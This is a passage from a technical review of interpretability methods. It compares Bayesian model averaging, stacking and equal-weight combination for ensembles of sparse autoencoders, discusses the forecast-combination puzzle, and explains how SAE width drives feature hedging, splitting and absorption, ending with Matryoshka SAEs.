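Le and Clarke give an example in which requiring the weights to sum to 1 makes the prediction worse. The true outcome is the sum of the effects of two unrelated variables, and each of two models predicts the outcome from a different one. With the constraint, stacking gives each model a weight of 1/2, so the prediction is half the size it should be. Without it, each model gets a weight of 1.

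Averaging an ensemble of SAEs dilutes rare features, such as a latent that only one of eight SAEs has. Letting the weights sum to eight would restore that latent's full contribution, but it would also multiply by eight everything that all the SAEs already reconstruct. Requiring the weights to sum to one is therefore reasonable for whole SAEs trained on the same activations. A researcher could avoid this constraint by fitting a separate weight for each latent, which amounts to retraining part of the decoder.

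### What Yao and colleagues found

In Yao and colleagues' simplest simulation, the data came from a Gaussian with mean 3.4, and the eight candidates were Gaussians with means 1 through 8. BMA moved all its weight to the candidate with mean 3 as the sample grew. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted better except in extremely small samples. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 made BMA worse, because each copy received its own prior probability, but didn't affect stacking.

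The second simulation used regressions with 15 predictors, each with a modest effect. When every candidate contained just one predictor, stacking of probabilities did best at nearly all sample sizes, from 5 to 200. BMA did better than choosing one model in small samples, but that advantage disappeared as the data grew. When the candidates included the true model, which contained all 15 predictors, most methods found it in large samples. BMA did not, because the priors on the coefficients penalized large models too heavily, even though this M-closed setting is supposed to be its strength.

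In a smaller example that more closely resembles training SAEs with different seeds, Yao and colleagues ran the same approximate fitting procedure from two starting points and got two different solutions. The stacked combination was closer to the correct answer than either solution alone, but did not match it exactly.

One test on real data compared eight models of whether 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch from a well contaminated with arsenic to a safe one. Most of the weight went to a flexible model, and the most complicated model got very little. Stacking also gave 9% to a plain logistic regression, although the flexible model included it as a special case. The flexible model behaved implausibly at very short distances, and the logistic regression partly corrected this.

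Yao and colleagues found that stacking was unstable in very small samples, with unreliable held-out scores when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter. This shouldn't be a problem when fitting eight weights to a million tokens.

### Pseudo-BMA

Pseudo-BMA replaces the marginal likelihood with $\exp(s_k)$, where $s_k$ is the model's total log score on held-out data, and makes each weight proportional to it. The weights are much less sensitive to priors, but the total still grows with the number of observations, so they still concentrate on one model, as in BMA.

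A variant called pseudo-BMA+ allows for chance differences. It randomly reweights the observations many times, computes the pseudo-BMA weights each time and averages them. In the earlier example, with an advantage of 800 nats and a chance variation of 28,000, the better SAE would score higher in about 51% of the repetitions and so get about 51% of the weight. If its advantage were 1.6 nats per token, it would score higher every time and get all the weight. Pseudo-BMA+ also scores each model separately, so it cannot give extra weight to SAEs whose errors cancel.

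Yao and colleagues generally recommend stacking. They suggest pseudo-BMA+ when stacking requires too much computation, or as a starting point for finding the stacking weights. Computation is a weak reason to avoid stacking SAEs. For eight Gemma SAEs, producing and reconstructing a million held-out activations takes about a thousandth of the arithmetic used to train the SAEs.

### Stacking models written by a language model

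Spreading the weight does not guarantee better predictions. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) modified a method in which a language model reads a problem description and writes many small statistical models, which are then combined by BMA. They replaced the BMA weights with stacking weights and added a penalty for moving far from the BMA weights.

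They generated 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict county losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. A higher held-out score is better:

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Score with BMA | Score with stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
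| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA collapsed with only 20 training counties per task, so collapse does not require millions of observations. Bhide and colleagues argue that the stacking weights better represent uncertainty about the models. The scores do not test that claim directly, and ten held-out counties per task may be too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy.

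### Choosing a method for SAEs

BMA is most useful to someone who has few labelled examples and suspects that one simple model is nearly right. For example, a researcher with 200 labelled sentences might compare classifiers that each use a few SAE latents to detect legal citations. The labels are outcomes to predict, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation it has already received. With only 200 labels, the researcher may be unsure which classifier is best, and the posterior inclusion probabilities then show which latents are probably needed.

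Duplicate latents make inclusion probabilities misleading. Suppose eight latents for French are nearly identical, and models with exactly one of them have a total probability of 96%. Each latent then has an inclusion probability of only 12%. The common rule of keeping variables above 50% would discard all eight. *Optimal predictive model selection* describes a case where this rule keeps no variables and predicts very poorly, and recommends using joint inclusion probabilities to untangle correlated variables. In the French example, a researcher should report the probability that the model includes at least one of the eight.

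Stacking suits an ensemble whose members differ in width or architecture. A wide SAE may have a lower error than a narrow one and still make different mistakes. Equal weights would not reflect the difference in error. The researcher should fit the weights on one set of documents and measure the ensemble's error on another.

### Why the weights say little about concepts

Both methods give each SAE a single weight. An SAE with 16,000 latents may contain a clear latent for legal citations and thousands that nobody can describe, and all of them share that weight.

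The weights also depend on reconstruction, which can be good even when the latents are poor. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that, with a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary that reconstructs best can be one whose latents each mix several concepts. A BMA weight close to 1 for such an SAE would mean only that it fitted better than the other candidates.

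Rare concepts barely affect stacking weights. Suppose a latent fires on one token in ten million and removes 100 units of squared error each time. It lowers the average error by 0.00001, compared with a total of 717 for the Gemma base SAE. Stacking could give the SAE containing this latent a weight of zero even if no other member had the latent.

A posterior inclusion probability applies to a single latent, but it only measures whether the latent helps to predict a label. For example, a latent for formal English might help to detect legal citations without representing them. The probability also doesn't measure how likely the latent is to reappear with another seed, which can only be measured by training more SAEs.

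## Why equal weights are hard to beat: the forecast-combination puzzle

Stacking needs enough data to estimate good weights. Economists have estimated weights for combining forecasts since the 1960s, but a plain average has often predicted as well or better, which they call the forecast-combination puzzle. Most of the evidence comes from datasets of a few dozen or a few hundred observations. Someone stacking SAEs can use millions of tokens, so the puzzle is a better guide to uses of SAEs where data are scarce.

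### How the puzzle got its name

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the expected squared error when combining two forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended the result to any number of forecasts in 1974.

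Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the covariance of the errors of forecasts $i$ and $j$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. If the forecasts are unbiased and the weights must sum to one, the best weights and the resulting error are

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

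Stacking of means would reach the same weights with unlimited data, except that it does not allow negative ones.

By definition, no fixed weights that sum to one can do better than $w^*$. But a forecaster has to estimate $\Sigma$ from past errors, and the resulting weights have often done worse than a simple average, even in Bates and Granger's own paper. In a 1989 review, Clemen asked what could explain the robustness of the simple average.

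Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, gave the puzzle its name. They forecast economic growth from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that used only past growth. Combinations often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, were the least sensitive to how well each forecast had done recently.

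Simple averages have remained competitive. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

### An example with two forecasts

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is $0.5\sqrt{1.2} \approx 0.548$, so the best weight for the first forecast is

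$$w_1^* = \frac{1.2 - 0.548}{1 + 1.2 - 2 \times 0.548} \approx 0.59$$

and the second gets 0.41. The combination has an error of 0.815. Equal weights give 0.824. The better forecast alone has an error of 1, so plain averaging already achieves most of the possible improvement, and the best weights would lower the error by only another 1.1%.

According to Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025), estimating the weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ past observations raises the expected error by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$ in the best case, when the errors behave the same way throughout. Two forecasts need only one free weight, so the increase is about $1/T$, which cancels the 1.1% gain at about 90 observations.

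The error of the combination grows with the square of the distance from the best weight:

$$\text{error}(w) \approx 0.815 + 1.105\,(w - 0.59)^2$$

Equal weights always miss by 0.09. An estimated weight is right on average but varies from sample to sample. With independent observations, its typical miss (one standard deviation) and the expected error are:

| Observations | Typical miss | Error with estimated weight | Error with equal weights |
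|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
| 90 | 0.09 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.815 | 0.824 |

Ninety quarterly observations take more than 22 years to collect.

### Estimation error

The example illustrates the most common explanation of the puzzle. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that when the best weights are close to equal, the noise from estimating them is enough to make the simple average more accurate. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, put this argument on a more general footing by treating the weight as a random quantity from the start. For two forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a weight estimated independently of them, the extra variance is

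$$\text{var}(w)\times\text{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

If the weight and the forecasts come from the same data, the weight may be correlated with the forecasts, which can bias the combination even though neither forecast is biased.

Claeskens and colleagues tested this on simulated series in which each value depended on the two before it. One forecast used the latest value and the other used the value before that, with 30 observations for estimating the weight. When the two forecasts were about equally good, the estimated optimal weight raised the error by 3% to 4% in most cases, close to the 3.3% that the $1/T$ rule predicts. When one forecast was much better, the estimated weight gave a lower error than equal weights despite the small sample. In the most unequal case, the error fell from 2.71 to 2.28, or about 16%.

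They also tried simpler weights that ignore covariances and are inversely proportional to each forecast's error variance. These achieved most of the gain in the most unequal case (an error of 2.32) and increased the error by at most 1.2% when the forecasts were about equally good. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights from little data.

Estimation error therefore explains the puzzle well when samples are small and forecasts are similar, but it cannot explain a simple average winning by a wide margin in a large, stable sample.

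### Small possible gains

Estimation error of a few percent can cancel the gain from the best weights only if that gain is no more than a few percent. Elliott (2011) studied how large the gain can be in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. This can happen even when some pairs of forecasts are more correlated than others. For example, four forecasts could be arranged in a ring, with each closely correlated with its two neighbours and less so with the one opposite. If the row sums are nearly equal, the possible gain is usually small.

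Elliott and Liao checked how close real forecasts come to this, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and were positively correlated, as expected of people who see much the same information. They then drew random correlation matrices with these properties for groups of four to eight forecasters, keeping only those whose best weights were not negative. In the vast majority, the best weights would have improved on averaging by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 observations, having to estimate the weights makes the combined forecast about 6% worse, which outweighs the possible gain in nearly all cases.

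Averaging has less of an advantage in the survey than the word "puzzle" suggests. Elliott and Liao looked at 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 periods in common. On data not used to fit the weights, averaging beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups.

Conditions in Europe favour averaging even more. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) examined 21 experts' forecasts of euro-area growth over 35 quarters. The experts' errors had similar variances, and the correlations between them were around 0.995. By the $(m-1)/T$ rule, estimating the weights would raise the error by 57%. But averaging can't help much either. If every correlation were exactly 0.995, the average of all 21 forecasts would have an error only 0.5% lower than one expert's.

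This explanation depends on which forecasts are in the pool. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that researchers often remove poor forecasts before combining the rest, so the remaining forecasts should get similar weights. They also suspect publication bias, because researchers tend not to emphasise the simple average when it does badly. In one of their examples, one forecast comes from the true model and the other is a constant. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the noise, averaging the two eventually gives an error 25% higher than using the true model's forecast alone.

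### Weights that go out of date

Stock and Watson found it hard to explain their results with a theory that assumes a stable environment. If the best weights change over time, a regression on past data estimates their past average, which may be wrong for the next forecast. Using only recent data helps, but it leaves fewer observations, so the estimated weights are noisier.

In the two-forecast example, suppose the forecaster knows the best weights exactly, 0.59 and 0.41, and then the forecasts swap accuracies, so that the second becomes the better one. The old weights now give an error of 0.851, while equal weights still give 0.824. The old weights were 1.1% better than equal weights before the swap and are 3.3% worse after it, because they are now twice as far from the best weights as equal weights are, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

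A change of this kind can make estimated weights do worse than equal weights, no matter how many past observations are available. But it is harder to test as a general explanation, because a researcher can nearly always find some change in decades of economic data.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that when the average of the US survey forecasts was too high or too low in one quarter, it tended to err in the same direction in the next. Using this pattern to correct the combined forecasts improved both the optimal combination and the mean. The corrected optimal combination beat the uncorrected mean, as theory predicts, but the corrected mean was better still.

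### Tests that can hardly tell the combinations apart

A study can find no significant difference between estimated and equal weights even when one exists. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated pairs of forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. They estimated the weights on half of the data and used the other half to test whether the estimated weights gave more accurate forecasts than equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the standard test detected the improvement less than half the time.

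The test has so little power partly because the error changes little near the best weight. Both combinations also use the same forecasts, whose variability can obscure the effect of different weights. Low power explains why studies so often report that estimated weights are no better than equal ones. It does not by itself explain why the simple average should come out ahead, so estimation error is still part of the explanation.

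Frazier and colleagues attribute the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting each model separately and then fitting the weights. They recommend fitting the models and weights together where possible, which removed the puzzle in their forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns. This remedy would defeat the purpose of an ensemble of SAEs. An averaged ensemble of ReLU SAEs is mathematically a single wide SAE, so training all the members together to minimise the ensemble's loss would amount to training that wide SAE.

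### When estimated weights win

Estimated weights do best when some forecasts are much better than others, when errors tend to cancel, or when there is plenty of data. The method that came second overall in the M4 competition had plenty of data because it learned its weighting rule from the whole collection of series. The rule used 42 features of each series to set the weights on nine standard forecasting models.

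Redundant forecasts can also make a plain average do badly. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasts, two with independent errors around the best possible prediction and six that nearly duplicated one another. The ideal combination uses only the first two. With 100 observations, the plain average of all eight had an error of 1.74, and a combination with estimated weights had an error of 1.61. The best method, with an error of 1.53, chose the subset whose plain average had done best in the past. Because it weights the chosen forecasts equally, it avoids most of the estimation.

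A method can also model the mistakes that forecasters share. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) splits forecasters' errors into a part common to all of them and a part specific to each, then estimates the weights. The resulting forecasts of economic series were more accurate than those from equal weights.

A compromise is to move the estimated weights $\hat{w}$ part of the way towards equality:

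$$w = \lambda\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{m} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{w}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

In the two-forecast example with 90 observations, equal and estimated weights both have an expected error of 0.824. Weights halfway between them reduce it to 0.819, and the best possible is 0.815. But the best $\lambda$ is also unknown. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) estimates it from the data, and its method moves almost all the way to equal weights when the rows of $\Sigma$ have nearly equal sums. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) instead starts from the simple average and looks for information in the individual forecasts that the average misses.

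### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Gadgil and colleagues tested only fixed weights, so we have to infer how much estimated weights would help an SAE ensemble. For members that differ only in their seed, equal weights are best by symmetry. In *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, Krüger (2026) proves more generally that equal weights are optimal whenever all forecasts have the same expected error and every pair disagrees by the same expected amount. This result covers squared error for vectors, which researchers use to score SAE reconstructions.

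After training, the eight SAEs have slightly different errors, and a million held-out tokens could be enough to detect the differences. Stacking would do no harm here, but the gain would be tiny and hardly worth the effort. On Gemma, the base SAEs had a shared error of about 165 and a seed-dependent error of about 551, which gave the ensemble an error of 234. Suppose the seed-dependent part varied between SAEs with a standard deviation of 5%, while the shared part stayed the same. The best weights would then lower the ensemble's error by about 0.2, or less than 0.1%.

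### SAEs of different widths

The case for equal weights is much weaker when the members differ in width or architecture. They are no longer interchangeable, and there are enough data to estimate how they differ. The $(m-1)/T$ rule shows how far this is from economic forecasting:

| What is combined | Members | Observations | Cost of estimating the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecasts of euro-area growth | 21 | 35 quarters | 57% |
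| Simulated economic forecasts | 7 | 100 observations | 6% |
| SAE reconstructions | 8 | 1 million tokens | 0.0007% |
| Classifiers built on SAE latents | 8 | 300 labelled sentences | 2.3% |

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the third row understates the penalty. But even if a million tokens carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the penalty would be 0.07%.

Suppose a narrow SAE has an error of 10, a wide one has an error of 6, and the average product of their errors is 5 (all invented figures). The best weights are 1/6 for the narrow SAE and 5/6 for the wide one, for an error of 5.83. Equal weights give an error of 6.5. Ignoring the covariance, as Smith and Wallis advise for small samples, gives the narrow SAE a weight of 3/8 and an error of 6.09. Both are worse than using the wide SAE alone. With so many tokens available, a researcher has no reason to ignore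 the covariance.

### Few labels, or different text

Data are scarce again when fitting the weights requires human labels. Suppose a researcher trains a separate classifier on the latents of each of eight SAEs to detect legal citations, and wants to combine their scores. With 300 labelled sentences, the rule implies that estimating the weights adds 2.3% to the squared error. This is only a rough guide, because the rule is about squared error and not the share of correct answers. All eight classifiers read the same activations, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes, which limits what better weights could gain. If they are about equally accurate, averaging their scores is the sensible default. If one is clearly worse, it may be better to drop it and average the rest than to estimate eight weights.

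A change of text can be a problem however many tokens the researcher has. Koriagin and colleagues' general SAE and the version they retrained on UN debates give an idea of the size of the risk, since each explained far more variance on its own kind of text (85.0% for the retrained SAE against 69.3% on UN debates, and 51.5% against 71.9% on general text). They did not combine these two SAEs. If the errors of the two had a correlation of 0.5 on both kinds of text, weights fitted on UN debates would give the retrained SAE 82%, with these results:

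| Test text | Weights fitted on UN debates | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| General text | 60.8% | 71.6% |

The fitted weights gain 2.6 percentage points on the text they were fitted to and lose 10.8 on the other.

An SAE researcher can often get a sample of the new text and refit the reconstruction weights on it, whereas economists cannot collect next year's data in advance. Refitting needs no labels, because the target is the activation itself, so it takes only a pass through the language model and the SAEs. If the new text is unavailable or keeps changing, equal weights are the safer choice among SAEs of similar quality.

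## How the width of a model changes the concepts it isolates

The weights in an ensemble control how much each SAE contributes, but they cannot correct a mistake that every SAE makes. Some mistakes come from an SAE's width, so SAEs of the same width share them. A narrow SAE tends to use one latent for several features that often occur together. A wide SAE tends to split general concepts among several latents, so a latent that seems to represent the general concept may miss some cases.

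### Hedging in an SAE with one latent

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) define hedging as the blending of correlated features in an SAE too narrow to give each feature its own latent. They demonstrated it using an SAE with one latent and artificial activations made from two perpendicular features of length one. Feature 1 was active in 25% of the activations. Feature 2 was active in a fifth of those and never without feature 1, much as a legal citation occurs only in legal text.

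One might expect the latent to represent the more common feature and ignore the other. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. Leave out the biases and the sparsity penalty, and let the latent read and write along the same direction $d$, of length one. The reconstruction is then $(d \cdot x)\,d$ and the squared error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The best direction is the one that makes the average of $(d \cdot x)^2$ as large as possible. That average equals $d^\top M d$, where

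$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries on the diagonal are the probabilities of each feature being active, and the other two are the probability of both being active together. The best $d$ is the top eigenvector of $M$, meaning the direction that $M$ stretches the most without turning it. The stretching factors solve $\lambda^2 - 0.30\lambda + 0.01 = 0$, and the larger one is 0.262. The first row of $Md = \lambda d$ then gives

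$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} = \frac{0.262 - 0.25}{0.05} \approx 0.24$$

The latent therefore contains feature 2 at about 0.24 times the strength of feature 1. In the trained SAE, which also had biases, the ratio was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

The mixture pays because it helps more when both features are active than it hurts when feature 1 is alone:

| Active features | Share of activations | Error of a pure latent | Error of the mixed latent |
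|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 only | 20% | 0 | 0.053 |
| Both | 5% | 1 | 0.553 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the mixture, because the latent fires on the same activations either way.

Averaging across seeds doesn't remove the remaining error of 0.038 either, because every seed has the same best solution and the error is therefore all bias. Eight averaged copies would have eight latents between them and the same error, while a single SAE with two latents could reconstruct everything perfectly. Boosting would do better. In the same simplified calculation, a second SAE trained on the leftover error would learn a direction close to feature 2 and reduce the error to about 0.011. But the first latent would stay mixed, because boosting freezes it.

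The correlation between the two features affected what a single latent learned. When the features fired independently, the latent learned only feature 1. When feature 2 was more likely to fire without feature 1, the latent also contained a negative amount of feature 2. When the features were positively correlated but each could fire alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented hedging. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in both correlated cases.

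### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represent, they should lose those parts in the larger version. The hedging score measures how much the old latents' decoder vectors differ between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions, so a score of zero would mean no more difference than chance.

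Researchers tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2-2B. The score fell steeply as width increased and was much higher at widths up to 4,096 than at larger ones, but it never reached zero. The number of active latents and the choice of layer had much smaller effects.

In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Since web pages also use "rel" for other kinds of link, the old latent had probably mixed a general concept with its most common case.

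These results are stronger evidence against dividing a budget into SAEs of 1,000 latents than into SAEs of 16,000. The narrow SAEs that Gadgil and colleagues trained on Gemma had about 16,000 latents, enough to avoid the worst hedging. An expanded SAE would probably still hedge less, though the measurements only go up to half its width.

### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier example involving base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A small SAE had one latent for base64 text, and a larger one had separate latents for the letters in that text, the digits, and the parts that encoded readable text.

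Splitting need not be a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a small l. A researcher who wants the general concept can use both latents together, and one who cares about capitals can use them separately, which a single latent would not allow. The main drawback is that the researcher must notice that the two belong together when labelling them.

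### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and looks correct on most examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma SAE that fired on tokens starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. It did not fire on the token "short", although the language model could spell that word. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead.

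The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general latent did, but it was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero strongly reduced the language model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

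This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active at strength 1. Two separate latents, each with a value of 1, reconstruct both perfectly with an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also reconstructs both perfectly, but it needs a value of only $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The general latent can then be inactive on "short". A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but the arrangement still frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

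Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four. When the researchers made one feature fire only alongside another, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the decoder direction of the specific feature's latent combined both features.

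Absorption occurs only when one concept implies another, while hedging can occur whenever concepts are correlated. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but gives absorption more opportunities, because a specific latent can take over part of a general concept only if the SAE has room for that latent. Someone who uses a latent to detect biased or deceptive text, for example, could overlook absorption because the examples on which the latent fires don't include the cases it misses.

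### Does absorption really grow with width?

To measure absorption, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled activations, to recognise each first letter. They looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but the SAE's first-letter latents missed, and checked whether one other latent represented the letter instead. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correctly classified tokens for which this happened. It probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the general latent fires only weakly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

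Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, found the same trend with width in every design they had tried before they added Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside a large one. The comparison on Gemma 2-2B by Gadgil and colleagues seems to contradict it:

| Option | Absorption rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 0.0060 | 0.0001 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.0023 | 0.0007 |
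| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The expanded SAE is eight times as wide as the base SAE and has less than half the absorption. The difference is much larger than the margins of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sparsity is a better explanation. The expanded SAE was meant to have almost three times as many active latents per token as the base SAE, and absorption falls when an SAE has more active latents. Both SAEs also had far more active latents per token than the typical 20 to 200, which may be why all four absorption rates are below 1%. Karvonen and colleagues compared widths only among SAEs with 40 to 200 active latents per token, so their comparison is a better test of width alone.

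Dead latents may also have lowered the expanded SAE's absorption rate. Karvonen and colleagues first reported unusually little absorption in ReLU SAEs, then improved the training and found that ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, and a dead latent cannot absorb anything. If many of the expanded SAE's latents were also dead, its low rate would not be a sign of quality.

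The lower rate for bagging is hard to interpret. A bagged ensemble contains the latents of ordinary base SAEs, with the same gaps, so the lower rate does not mean that the latents improved. *SAEBench*'s version of the test counts a case only if another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's first-letter direction. Averaging eight SAEs divides each latent's contribution by eight, so the test could miss cases it would have counted in a single SAE.

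At a fixed and fairly low L0, the evidence still favours the claim that absorption grows with width. But these figures give no reason to prefer either one wide SAE or a boosted ensemble at similar L0, because the margins of 0.0023 and 0.0020 overlap. Gadgil and colleagues ran the test only on Gemma because smaller language models are too poor at spelling.

### Moving latents between SAEs of different widths

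A wide SAE's extra latents could represent concepts the narrow SAE lacks, or finer versions of concepts it already has. Leask and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another and measures the change in reconstruction error. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two from Gemma Scope.

Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one can lower the error, which suggests that the latent carries new information. It can also raise the error, because the smaller SAE already represents the same thing and the stitched SAE now adds it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, adding latents whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error. They called these novel latents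 and the others reconstruction latents.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were novel, meaning they had no close match in the smaller SAE, which had 768. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, squared error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The review draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so new information accounts for roughly half of its advantage.

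For reconstruction latents, Leask and colleagues instead grouped similar latents from the two SAEs, then replaced each group in the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger. Adding the novel latents and then making these swaps turned the smaller SAE into the larger one in small steps, and both stages lowered the error on average. The swaps also usually reduced the number of latents active at once, because the larger SAE represented the same information with fewer.

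### Is there one correct list of concepts?

The novel latents show that small SAEs are incomplete. Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find the language model's true features, meaning a unique, complete list of features that cannot be divided further. If large SAEs only added missing features, training ever larger ones would still be a way to complete that list.

But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Sparsity encourages such combinations. Suppose a language model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires on a blue square. The larger SAE is sparser, but it contains no new information and no longer represents colour and shape separately.

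Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each decoder vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The parts also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

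The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so the decomposition is far from complete, and much of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. A combination can also be a real unit for the language model, which may store facts about Einstein that do not follow from "German" and "scientist". The experiments are good evidence that widening an SAE does not bring it closer to one final list, at least on these two fairly small language models. They don't show that no such list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one does. They recommend trying several widths and choosing by the task.

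### Matryoshka SAEs

A researcher can also train several widths inside one SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a design named after nested Russian dolls. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. If $\hat{x}_{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_{(m)}$ measures how far their values are from sparse, the loss adds up all the levels:

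$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \beta_m \Big( \lVert x - \hat{x}_{(m)} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S_{(m)} \Big)$$

In the standard design, every $\beta_m$ is 1. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch of activations.

Nesting discourages absorption. If a latent for "starts with S" is in the first level and the latent for "short" is in a later one, the first level has to reconstruct the token "short" without the specific latent, so the loss would rise if the general latent failed to fire on it. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents had the least absorption of the seven designs in their updated comparison, and that absorption did not get worse with width. The Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, but their reconstructions were slightly less accurate at a given sparsity.

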